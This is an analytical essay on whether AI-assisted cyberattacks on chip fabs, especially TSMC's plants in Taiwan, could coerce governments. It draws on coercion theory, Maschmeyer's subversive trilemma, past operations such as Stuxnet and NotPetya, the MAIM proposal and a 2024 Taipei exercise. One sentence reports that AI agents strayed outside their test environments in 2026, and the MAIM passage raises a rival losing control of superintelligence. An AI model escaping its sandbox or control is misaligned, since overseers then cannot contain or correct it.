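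Fixing flaws may be harder for a fab than finding them. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that they can't update or monitor. A fab often can't do either, because updates have to wait for a planned stop and disconnecting an essential machine could halt the line. Suppose a machine's manufacturer and an attacker start looking for the same flaw at the same time. The manufacturer has a fix ready in 10 days and the attacker finds the flaw in 30, but the fab can't install the fix until its next maintenance stop, on day 90. The fab is exposed for 60 days. If better AI makes both sides ten times faster, the fix is ready in 1 day and the attacker finds the flaw in 3, so the fab is exposed for 87 days.

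A fab can reduce that exposure without modifying the machine by isolating it from the rest of the network and monitoring its traffic, which AI can help with, but this takes money and staff. The NCSC expects a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attackers and a large proportion that do not. TSMC can probably afford to keep pace, but many of its smaller suppliers may be unable to, and a stoppage at one of them could disrupt its customers, as the attack on MKS did.

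## Cyber coercion: theory and the historical record

Even if AI let a state halt fabs at will, the halts would count as coercion only if they made a government give in. For more than a decade, political scientists have studied whether cyber operations can do this, and they have found few successes.

### What makes a target give in

Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence tries to stop the target from doing something, such as selling arms to Taiwan. Compellence tries to make the target do something or undo what it has done. *Coercion and Cyberspace* (Gomez 2018) concentrates on compellence. Most theorists think compellence is harder, because everyone can see the target back down, whereas a deterred government can claim it never meant to act.

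Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, set out four requirements. The coercer has to make its demand clear, and the target has to believe the threat. Yielding has to cost the target less than holding out. The target also has to trust that the harm will stop if it complies. A simple inequality shows how the last three fit together. Let C be the cost of yielding, H the harm, p the probability of harm if the target refuses, and q the probability of harm if it yields. A target that cares about nothing else gives in when

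$$C < (p - q) \times H$$

Suppose a stoppage would cost a government $10 billion, and the government puts the probability of a stoppage at 80% if it refuses and 10% if it complies (the numbers are invented). It should accept any concession that costs it less than $7 billion. If it suspects that the attacker will probably strike even if it complies, and raises the 10% to 60%, that limit falls to $2 billion.

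Cyber operations are poorly suited to coercion. A state can display a missile without making it less useful, but if it shows a rival the flaw it would use against a fab, the rival can fix it. If the state shows nothing, the rival has little reason to believe the threat. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the signalling paradox. Even a state with skilled hackers may also have no attack ready when a crisis comes. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan) makes this point about retaliation and adds that the effects of cyber operations are uncertain.

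An attacker who hides its role also makes its demand harder to understand. Russia never acknowledged its cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid or said what it wanted, so analysts had to guess its purpose. Some read the attacks as a warning to the United States and NATO, while the political scientist Joseph Nye thought Russia might be reminding Ukraine of its vulnerability.

Assurance may be the hardest requirement. An intruder who promises to leave a network can't prove that it has removed every hidden foothold, whereas a target can see bombers withdraw. The harm also has to last long enough. *Applying Robert A. Pape's Denial Strategy to Computer Warfare* draws on Pape, a political scientist who studied bombing campaigns, for the condition that a coercer must keep up the pressure until the target concedes. A power cut that engineers repair in six hours may end before a government has had time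 to discuss a demand.

The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures came unusually close to meeting the requirements for coercion, and *On Cyber Coercion* (Sharp, 2017) uses it to examine whether cyber coercion can succeed. Hackers whom the American government linked to North Korea leaked Sony's emails, destroyed its data and demanded that it withdraw a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong Un. The demand was clear, and Sony could grant it without asking any government. Sony cancelled the film's planned release, then put it online and in independent cinemas about a week later. Hacking alone did not produce even this brief success, because the big cinema chains had dropped the film after the hackers threatened violence against audiences.

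### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), looks for the weakness in how cyber operations work. He classes hacking as subversion, meaning that the attacker secretly exploits flaws in a system that someone else designed and runs. A bomber can still do damage after the enemy has seen it. A hacker whom the victim discovers usually loses access, and the need to stay hidden limits three things:

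- **Speed:** how long the operation takes from the start of preparation to its effect.
- **Intensity:** how badly each target suffers, and how many targets there are.
- **Control:** how firmly the attacker holds the target system and how well it can predict and limit the effects.

Cyber attackers face a trilemma between speed, damage and precision, because improving one tends to worsen the other two. Attackers in a hurry study the system less and make more mistakes. To do more damage they need wider access, which gives more people a chance to notice them. To achieve a precise effect they have to prepare for longer and usually settle for fewer targets.

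Suppose, for illustration, that the staff of a fab have a 5% chance each month of noticing a hidden intruder. An attacker who prepares for a year inside one fab has a 54% chance of staying hidden (0.95¹²). An attacker who wants to stop five fabs together, each with its own security staff, has less than a 5% chance of staying hidden in all of them over the same year. Preparing for only six months raises that chance to 21% but leaves half as much time to learn how the fabs work.

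Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, using interviews, leaked documents and forensic reports. He expected conditions there to favour the attacker, because Russia has some of the world's most skilled hackers and many Ukrainian facilities use Russian technology. The table includes three of these operations. The preparation time for Stuxnet also comes from Maschmeyer, and the account of the Iranian case comes from Bahrami and colleagues.

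| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Duration | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | About 5 years | May have broken about 1,000 centrifuges | Disputed | Iran kept enriching uranium |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | 6 hours | None measurable |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power | 75 minutes | None measurable |
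| NotPetya, Ukraine, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Permanent loss of data | Ukraine kept its pro-EU course; US sanctions on Russia |
| Bank Sepah and Nobitex, Iran, June 2025 | Not public | Bank data reportedly erased; $90 million destroyed | Not established | Impossible to separate from the air war |

Stuxnet's makers wanted to delay Iran's nuclear programme and did not tell Iran that it could avoid losing more centrifuges by complying with a demand. Iran did accept limits on enrichment in 2013 and 2015, but only after years of sanctions on its oil and banks. The delay from Stuxnet may have given those sanctions more time to work.

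In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the hackers, a group known as Sandworm, needed five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to use them. The blackout affected less than 1% of the country's population, and few local news outlets covered it. Even this result depended on luck, because the power companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and done nothing. For the 2016 attack, Sandworm built malware that could in theory permanently damage equipment, but an error stopped that part from working.

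Both Ukrainian blackouts were short because staff switched the power back on by hand. Fabs have no such fallback, since nobody can align a wafer to within a few nanometres by hand. The Ukrainian recovery times are therefore a poor guide to how long a fab would be down.

NotPetya did far more harm. Maschmeyer estimates that it reduced Ukraine's 2017 GDP by about 0.5%. It spread by itself to 65 countries, and its victims included the Russian state oil company Rosneft. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the data, so victims could not end the harm by complying. Two months later, an association agreement that brought Ukraine closer to the EU came fully into force. Sandworm spent about twelve months, longer than it had spent on NotPetya, developing BadRabbit, a more controlled successor that hit only about 200 targets in October 2017.

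These cases fit the trilemma partly because Maschmeyer counts a failed effect or a quick repair as a lack of control, so almost any disappointing operation will seem to confirm the theory. Five operations in one conflict are also a small sample, and he acknowledges that none of them tested his prediction about attackers who increase only their speed. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors in his low estimate of what cyber operations can achieve.

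### The attacks on Iran

The recent attacks on Iran, which Bahrami and colleagues attribute to Israel, are harder to explain with the theory. In October 2021 hackers disabled about 80% of Iran's 4,300 filling stations, and in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to improve its defences, they disabled about 70%. The group said it could have disabled every station but chose not to. In June 2022 hackers attacked a steelworks in Khuzestan, spilling molten steel and starting a fire, after using cameras to check that nobody was on the floor. Two other steel companies were hit at the same time.

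The June 2025 attacks came during Israel's twelve-day air campaign. On June 17, hackers reportedly erased data at Bank Sepah, which is linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its cash machines stopped working. The next day they took $90 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses from which nobody can recover it, which suggests they wanted to destroy the money rather than steal it.

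These operations were intense, fairly well controlled and, in the case of the filling stations, repeatable. An operation like the one at the steelworks would be a serious threat to a fab. Yet Bahrami and colleagues, who regard Israel's campaign as the closest any state has come to a strategic cyber weapon, record "no confirmed behavioral change" in Iran. If they have the facts right, technical success is not enough to coerce a government. Iran and Israel were also fighting over interests that both governments considered vital, which no plausible petrol shortage would have outweighed.

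### Counting concessions

The standard source on how often cyber coercion works is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a list of publicly reported operations between pairs of rival states. According to Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, version 2.0 contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61% of them, simple disruption 28%, and more serious attacks that degrade systems 10.7%. On the dataset's severity scale of one to ten, where ten means mass deaths, few incidents reach five or six and none goes higher.

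Targets made concessions in 2.8% of the 433 incidents in the newer version of the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID), compared with 4.5% of the 266 in version 1.5. Both rates work out to about 12 concessions, so the rate fell because the dataset grew, not because there were fewer concessions. At the old rate, the 167 added incidents would have included seven or eight more concessions. Perhaps incidents that lead to concessions become better known, so the researchers had already found them. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of 429 incidents for the newer version, which barely changes the rate.

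The measured success rate of cyber coercion depends on what counts as a concession. In *Cyber Compellence*, Jensen, Valeriano and Maness (2017) looked for an observable, near-term change in the target's behaviour. They found concessions only occasionally, usually after American operations and often after ones that degraded a system. This test misses secret promises and slow changes of policy. It could also count decisions that the target would have made without the attack.

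The 2.8% figure understates coercion's success rate in one respect, because it includes spying, which usually involves no demand. If all 12 concessions followed disruption or degradation, the rate for those two types combined would be about 7%. If all 12 followed degradation, the rate for that type, with some 46 incidents, would be about 26%, which is the most generous reading of the data. The dataset also omits threats that worked without being carried out, since those produce no incident.

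Research on economic sanctions shows that measured success rates can vary widely with how researchers define success. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott judged that sanctions had succeeded in 40 of 115 cases, but Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only five of the 40. A low single-digit success rate for cyber operations might therefore reflect strict coding, or the general difficulty of coercion, as much as any weakness specific to cyber operations.

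*Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2019) avoids having to identify concessions by comparing the timing of cyberattacks in Ukraine with the timing of the fighting. The attacks had no visible effect on what forces on the ground did, and hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. Data from Syria gave a similar result. But an army under fire has more urgent worries than a computer outage, so this is only weak evidence about how a government at peace would respond to a months-long chip shortage.

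Targets may also retaliate. After Iran launched destructive cyberattacks on Albania in 2022 for hosting an Iranian opposition group, Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered invoking NATO's mutual-defence clause. Maness and colleagues conclude that people tend to exaggerate the effect of cyber operations, and they see these operations partly as complements to larger coercive campaigns. On that view, an attack on Taiwan's fabs would be more likely to matter alongside a quarantine of the island than alone.

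### Volt Typhoon and threats held in reserve

China may already be using hidden access as a threat without attacking anything. In 2023 Microsoft and American agencies exposed a Chinese state-backed hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 the agencies said it had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. Its targets made little sense for spying, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war with the United States.

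China publicly denies this. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 had made remarks that the Americans present took as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan. If the Americans understood correctly, China had conveyed roughly what it wanted (less American support for Taiwan) without setting a deadline or stopping any service.

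A vague threat of this kind is better suited to deterrence than to compellence. It can work as long as American officials believe that some of the access survives, and their own public warnings have helped make it credible. But network owners also learned from those warnings what to look for, which probably weakened the threat. The Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy said that cyber capabilities held in reserve do little to deter on their own. Nobody outside government can check whether this threat has deterred Washington, because there would be no incident to count if it had.

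No comparable access to fabs has been publicly reported. The hackers known to have spent years inside chip companies' networks were stealing designs. Carrying out a threat against fabs would also hurt China's own chip buyers, unlike an attack on American water systems.

### Does AI remove the old limits?

Bahrami and colleagues argue that the old limits on cyber operations came from the people who carry them out, who can study only so many systems and run only so many campaigns. AI agents could search for flaws continuously, keep several routes into a target open and adapt when the target changes. Four of the five authors work for Cisco or for Dreadnode, which develops AI agents for hacking, so the argument should be treated with some caution. Maschmeyer's three terms are a good way to test it.

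AI helps attackers most with speed. Sandworm spent fourteen months learning to use the Ukrainian control systems, mostly through study, which a capable model might shorten a lot. Recent tests of AI systems on simulated networks support this. However, a model can't make wafers move through a fab faster.

The case is weaker for intensity. An attacker with AI can enter more plants, but each one still adds to the risk of discovery. In the five-fab example, cutting preparation from a year to six months raised the chance of staying hidden from 5% to 21%. If AI also made defenders twice as likely to notice an intruder each month, the chance would fall back to about 4%. Bahrami and colleagues reply that the attacker needs only one way in while the defender has to protect everything. That is true for a single break-in, but an attacker who wants five separately run fabs to fail together has to break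 into all five, and the defenders may need to catch only one of the break-ins.

Maschmeyer uses "control" to mean the attacker's hold over the system and the attack's effects, while Bahrami and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker can repeat the attack and that the threat of it deters. AI could make attacks easier to repeat without making their effects easier to predict. As evidence, Bahrami and colleagues cite Israel's use of AI to choose bombing targets, which raised the number of targets produced from about 50 a year to 100 a day, but this has little bearing on whether malware will do what its makers expect. In 2026, AI agents strayed outside their test environments, which suggests that AI could even reduce control.

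Their best evidence of control is the brief loss of power in Caracas as American forces entered in January 2026. Hackers can evidently produce an effect on schedule, at least once and against a much weaker opponent. Public accounts do not establish that AI made this possible, and the attacks on Iran's filling stations in 2021 and its steelworks in 2022 happened before today's AI agents existed.

Bahrami and colleagues then claim that once AI has solved the technical problems, cyber operations will work as coercion. They have a good answer to the signalling paradox. A state that can keep finding new flaws can reveal one without using up its threat, so p rises. But q may rise as well, because the target has less reason to trust a promise to stop from a state that can always find another way in. If p goes from 50% to 90% while q goes from 10% to 50%, the gap is still 40 points, and the target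 has no more reason to concede than before.

They also suggest comparing how fast an attacker does damage with how fast the victim repairs it. If hackers disable twelve machines a day and engineers restore ten, sixty machines will be down after a month, and the pressure will be continuous, as Pape thought it had to be. A fab could stop this by cutting its connections, but it might have to halt production to do so. For chipmakers, this is the most worrying version of the argument, but it assumes that the attacker keeps its access for a month while everyone is looking for it. Maschmeyer expects AI to help both sides and thinks the trilemma will probably still hold.

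### Gradual attrition

Some strategists think concessions are the wrong measure of cyber campaigns, because a rival that loses a little output every year becomes weaker whether or not it gives in. Harknett and Smeets argue that cyber campaigns can alter the balance of power by themselves and without violence. Lonergan (2022) describes a related school of thought, which holds that states should operate continuously in cyberspace instead of relying on deterrence. Its supporters expect rivals to learn what each will tolerate through this constant contact, and to settle on unwritten rules as a result.

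*A new and better quiet option* (Maschmeyer 2023) distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulating a government's policy, eroding its strength, and overthrowing it. Maschmeyer finds that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. Erosion also suffers less from the trilemma of speed, intensity and control, since it has no deadline and doesn't need to cause an exact amount of harm. AI would be of real help with erosion, because a state could fail many times and keep trying.

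There is little historical evidence for erosion. Of the five operations against Ukraine, only NotPetya had a measurable effect on the balance of power, and Maschmeyer thinks its scale was an accident. The attack also led to sanctions on Russia and criminal charges against six of its military intelligence officers.

In the 2021 article, Maschmeyer expects cyber operations to tip the balance in a long rivalry only when the two sides are closely matched and neither is growing exponentially. The United States and China may be close enough in AI, but the chip supply is growing very fast. If the output of AI accelerators would otherwise rise by 40% in a year, attacks that removed 5% of that year's output would still leave growth of 33%.

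A state that only wanted to slow a rival might accept such modest results, but the prospects for coercion are discouraging. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022), a reply to Healey, argues that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. In a crisis over Taiwan, the attacker's goals would be both important and urgent.

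## Who would gain and who would lose: the strategic arguments

A state that could halt fabs would still have to decide whether it would gain more than it lost by doing so. Most published arguments about this kind of decision concern an invasion of Taiwan or attacks on data centres, and not all of them apply to a cyber operation against fabs.

### The silicon shield

The traditional view is that chips protect Taiwan. According to Asia Times, the journalist Craig Addison coined the term "silicon shield" in 2000. Addison (2001) called Taiwan's role as a supplier of silicon and hardware an effective defence against Chinese aggression.

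Addison later explained on the chip-industry site SemiWiki that the theory has had two versions. In the original, the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its own supply of electronics, as it had intervened after Iraq invaded oil-rich Kuwait in 1990. By 2009 much of Taiwan's electronics production had moved to China, and Addison's documentary that year argued instead that China would hold back because an attack would hurt its own economy. Andy Grove of Intel had called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction" (Taipei Times, 2009). Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a similar case in an interview, saying an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides (Taipei Times, 2022).

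Estimates of China's dependence on Taiwan's chips vary. Asia Times puts Taiwan's share of China's semiconductors at about a third, while the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?* puts its share of China's chip imports at up to 60%. Both could be right, because the second figure leaves out chips that China makes itself. Neither figure measures China's supply of AI accelerators.

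Critics doubt that chips affect whether China invades Taiwan or the United States defends it. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the "silicon shield" a myth and notes that the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, long before the island made advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Beijing would want Taiwan just as much if the island were a poor farming society. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, argues that this view misunderstands deterrence. China's old motives explain why it wants Taiwan, but it has not invaded in 75 years because the costs outweighed the benefits, and chips are now part of that calculation.

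McKinney's argument is stronger, though nobody can say how much weight Beijing gives to chips. Chips would probably matter more in a decision about a cyber operation than in one about invasion. A government might accept almost any economic loss to gain Taiwan, but halting a few fabs would not bring unification. However, the shield is weak against small attacks. A smaller stoppage would do less harm to China's own economy, and few people would expect Washington to fight over a week of lost wafers as it did over Kuwait.

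### The closing window

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that the AI race could turn Taiwan's "silicon shield" into a reason to attack. American export controls increasingly deny China the best chips made in Taiwan, so China has less to lose if the fabs stop. The United States has more to lose, because its AI companies rely on those fabs for nearly all their most powerful processors. TSMC's new plants in Arizona will gradually reduce that reliance, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. A Chinese government that feared falling behind in AI would therefore do best to act before then.

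They offer evidence that the chip shortage hurts China. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that the country had limited computing power, and the AI company DeepSeek delayed a model because it lacked chips. But they give reasons for Beijing to hold back, including a fragile economy and doubts about its army's readiness. They expect politics to remain the most important factor in any decision about Taiwan.

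The argument also depends on whether Chinese leaders think a decisive breakthrough in AI is near. Defense One (2025) reported that Chinese state media increasingly expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human ability across most tasks, by 2029. But Mazarr, of the RAND think tank, finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which the use of AI matters as much as the power of the best models. State media are a poor guide to what Xi believes, so the question remains open.

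Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write about military action, so applying their argument to cyber operations is an inference. Their point about unequal dependence carries over easily, but their point about timing does not. A war could cut American companies off from Taiwan's fabs for years, whereas a cyber stoppage ends when engineers restore production. To exploit the window, China would have to keep output down for a long time. An attack would also give the United States a strong reason to speed up construction in Arizona, which would close the window sooner.

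China's dependence on Taiwan's chips is also changing. McKinney points out that export controls push China to find substitutes, so it would lose less if those chips disappeared. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* describes both the United States and China as trying to escape their reliance on the island. If China's reliance falls faster than America's, Beijing gains by waiting. American reliance may fall slowly, since TSMC is still putting most of its new plants in Taiwan.

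A state in a race cares about its relative position, and an attack on Taiwan's fabs could worsen China's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American companies add 100 units of AI computing power in a year, 90 of them from Taiwan. China adds 15, with 5 from its own fabs and 10 from Taiwanese-made chips that it buys or smuggles. The table shows what happens if an attack halves Taiwan's output for the year, and if Washington then ends all sales to China and stops the smuggling.

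| China's own fabs make | American lead before the attack | After the attack | After Washington cuts China off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of its 15 units | 6.7 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 12 of its 15 units | 6.7 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |

In the first case China ends up much further behind than it started, and in the second it gains ground. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the same objection about a war, since China might lose its foreign chips while the United States kept Intel's plants and TSMC's Arizona plants. China still obtains some restricted chips. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, including an Nvidia employee, for smuggling servers with high-end Nvidia chips to China. One case isn't enough to estimate the size of that supply.

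### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In their MAIM proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any state, not just China, has a reason to sabotage a rival's AI if that rival is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In their view, the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case the AI itself could threaten everyone. They hope that the prospect of sabotage will deter states from starting such projects.

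Their escalation ladder begins with espionage and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against other targets. The lower steps give the rival a chance to back down.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published RAND's criticism in the same month as the proposal. Mazarr's later essay restates their main objections:

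- **Credibility:** neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.
- **Knowledge:** intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war.
- **Trigger:** AI improves in many small steps, so there is no obvious point at which to attack.

Some critics fear that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoia and might attack by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the plan circular because states would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept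 inspections, but would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that an "intelligence recursion", the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, is a usable trigger. They cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They add that threats can work without exact limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid by hacking. The grid example is weak support, because rivals have many other reasons not to attack it. Their best reply is that poor knowledge and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without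 MAIM.

RAND also objected that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having it sabotaged. In the inequality for coercion, C < (p − q) × H, the loss from yielding (C) then equals the harm from the attack (H), so the threat can't make yielding the better choice. Even if sabotage were certain after a refusal and certain not to happen after compliance, the state would be indifferent between the two. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a determined rival towards less dangerous methods or make it spend heavily on protection. Threatening other assets as well would raise H, but it would also bring the two sides closer to war.

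In some ways, chip plants suit this scheme better than data centres. There are few advanced fabs, so an attacker would not need to reach hundreds of sites. MIRI suggests setting limits at advanced chip fabrication or large concentrations of computing power, because these are easier to monitor than AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for "months or years", but give no calculation or example. Publicly known stoppages at chipmakers caused by cyber incidents have lasted days or weeks.

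Fabs are a poor target in an emergency. A project on the verge of superintelligence would already have its chips, and halting a fab would mainly reduce the computing power available to it months later. A state would therefore have to attack early, when it was least sure that the danger was real. A stoppage at TSMC would hurt phone makers, neutral countries and other AI companies as well as the project that caused the alarm.

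Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about AI's effect on deterrence. Others at RAND take the danger of an attack seriously but would rather make an attack pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr recommends a similar policy, along with promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to disarm the other that way. For chipmaking, resilience would mean spare capacity, stocks and independent plants, which are expensive but would also help after an earthquake.

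### Comparing the possible attackers

China has the clearest motive, but the United States and smaller powers could also gain from disrupting fabs. The table compares their positions.

| Attacker and target | Possible gain | Harm to itself | Likely retaliation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China against plants in Taiwan | Slower American AI, or pressure on Taipei | Fewer chips of every kind | Tighter chip controls and sanctions | Export controls on rare earths, or a quarantine |
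| United States against Chinese fabs | Fewer Chinese AI chips | Fewer ordinary chips for American manufacturers | Disruption of Taiwan's fabs, or rare earth controls | Export controls on chips and machines |
| Smaller power against either | Time to catch up, or something to bargain with | Dearer ordinary chips | Sanctions or force from several larger states | Stealing AI models |

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves or to deny them to rivals. China could have both aims in Taiwan, but they would call for different attacks. To slow American AI, it would want the longest and most severe stoppage it could cause. To take over TSMC, it would want the plants to survive. If it instead wanted a concession from Taipei, it would need a stoppage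 that it could end once Taipei agreed.

In the Baker Institute's hypothetical campaign, China's pressure on shipping cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state-backed buyers then offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if Taipei accepts. A series of cyberattacks might also lower the share price, but investors would have to believe the attacks could continue. The Baker Institute considers its scenario unlikely, but McKinney cites a former Chinese official, Chen Wenling, who called in 2022 for seizing TSMC to protect China's industry.

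China can also limit exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and did so in 2025 in response to American technology restrictions. These limits, like its ban on gallium exports, are more useful for bargaining than a secret attack, and they leave Taiwan's fabs free to supply Chinese customers. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect this leverage to weaken over time, which would make cyber disruption relatively more attractive.

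**The United States.** Washington has much less reason to attack Chinese fabs, because it already openly restricts China's access to AI chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the broad export controls to October 2022. The controls also cover chipmaking machines. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that if China captured Taiwan's fabs, Washington could make them unusable by barring American companies from servicing them. Withholding service should also work to some extent against Chinese fabs that depend on American equipment.

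The case for sabotage would be stronger if export controls failed. McKinney notes that Chinese engineers achieved more with older-generation lithography machines than many observers expected. As China's own fabs improve, they become more valuable targets and harder to constrain with export controls.

American dependence on Taiwan is probably the best reason for the United States to show restraint. If it halted a Chinese fab and China halted one of TSMC's in return, American AI companies would lose far more computing power than Chinese ones. Secrecy would lower the risk of retaliation, but the United States would be the obvious suspect. Stuxnet suggests that the United States has accepted such risks before, though Iran could do much less in return than China could.

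Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. Sabotaging fabs would be less drastic than war and would do little harm to such a state's own AI development. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, which shows that a weaker state will sometimes attack AI infrastructure.

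A smaller power would have trouble slowing AI buildout in both the United States and China. It would have to disrupt Chinese fabs as well as Taiwan's, and few states could do either for long. A stoppage at TSMC would also anger China if Chinese customers lost chips, which could leave the attacker without a powerful protector. To demand something such as sanctions relief, the attacker would have to admit responsibility to the countries most able to punish it.

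Taiwan is a special case, because it might threaten its own plants. McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that it should threaten to destroy its advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded. The Global Taiwan Institute notes that their "broken nest" strategy also included targeting semiconductor plants in China, and argues that the strategy would not work as a deterrent. Disabling the machines would be a milder option, and McKinney cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that ASML can do this remotely to its EUV machines in Taiwan. The purpose would be to keep China from capturing working machines, so this does little to deter an attacker who wants them to stop anyway.

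### Disruption, blockade or invasion

A Council on Foreign Relations report cites an estimate that a war over Taiwan could cut global output by up to $10 trillion, or 10%. A government that wanted some of the effects of a war without that loss might prefer a cyber operation. It could deny, adjust or stop the operation and leave the chip plants standing, whereas an invasion would allow none of this and a blockade only part of it.

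Deniability could help China by giving other governments time to argue about who was responsible. But during a crisis over Taiwan, most people would suspect China even without proof. They might even blame it for an accident, such as a bad batch of chemicals, and China would have trouble proving its innocence. China could also create doubt without cyber operations. The Baker Institute points out that intermittent or informal interference with shipping would make it harder for Washington to decide whether to intervene.

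A hacker could in principle halt one fab, wait for a response and then halt another. But the hacker might not know how many wafers the attack had ruined, and the fab would take weeks to recover after the attack stopped. A quarantine is easier to control, because the attacker can see how many ships it stops and can switch between coastguard-style inspections and warships. That control is still imperfect, because shipowners and insurers may avoid the area altogether once missiles are being fired, even if Beijing wants some cargo to get through.

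Leaving the plant intact is most clearly valuable if China expects to own it one day. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the fabs would be of little use to China without American support, and the Baker Institute warns that Taiwanese staff might refuse to work or quietly do the job badly. McKinney thinks Chinese engineers would probably find a good enough solution in time. For a state that only wants to slow American AI, an intact fab is a disadvantage, because TSMC can resume production once it has removed the intruder and checked its machines.

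## Exercises, surveys and law on how states would respond

What a state gains by halting a fab depends partly on how other governments respond, and no government is publicly known to have had to make that choice. Researchers have studied the question through exercises, in which people play the governments, and through survey experiments. Lawyers have worked out which responses international law would allow.

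### The 2024 exercise in Taipei

In August 2024 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a firm policy towards China, ran an exercise in Taipei with the Taiwan Academy of Banking and Finance. According to FDD's *Targeting Taiwan* (2024), the 20 players, most of them senior Taiwanese banking and finance experts, formed teams for Taiwan, the United States and China. One scenario covered years of economic pressure, and the other, "The Ghost in the Machine", covered weeks and months of cyberattacks.

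In the cyber scenario, the China team wanted to disrupt Taiwanese society while leaving enough doubt about who was responsible to limit the American response. It attacked banks, payment systems and the power grid, and used civilian ships to cut undersea cables. It did not choose to attack fabs, although two of the 14 options the organisers offered came close to this. One was to disrupt major Taiwanese companies with cyberattacks, and the other was to hack product specifications so that manufacturers used the wrong materials.

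Players also scored each option from 1 to 10. The table gives the highest average scores for the cyber scenario.

| What players scored | Highest averages |
|---|---|
| Power to change Taiwan's decisions | International bank transfers 7.5, stock and futures markets 7.5, energy 7.4 |
| Taiwan's vulnerability | Energy 7.0, data and communications 6.6, stock and futures markets 6.5 |
| Pressure on politicians to act | Financial and payment systems 7.5, energy 7.4 |
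| Risk of spreading abroad | Financial system 6.1 |

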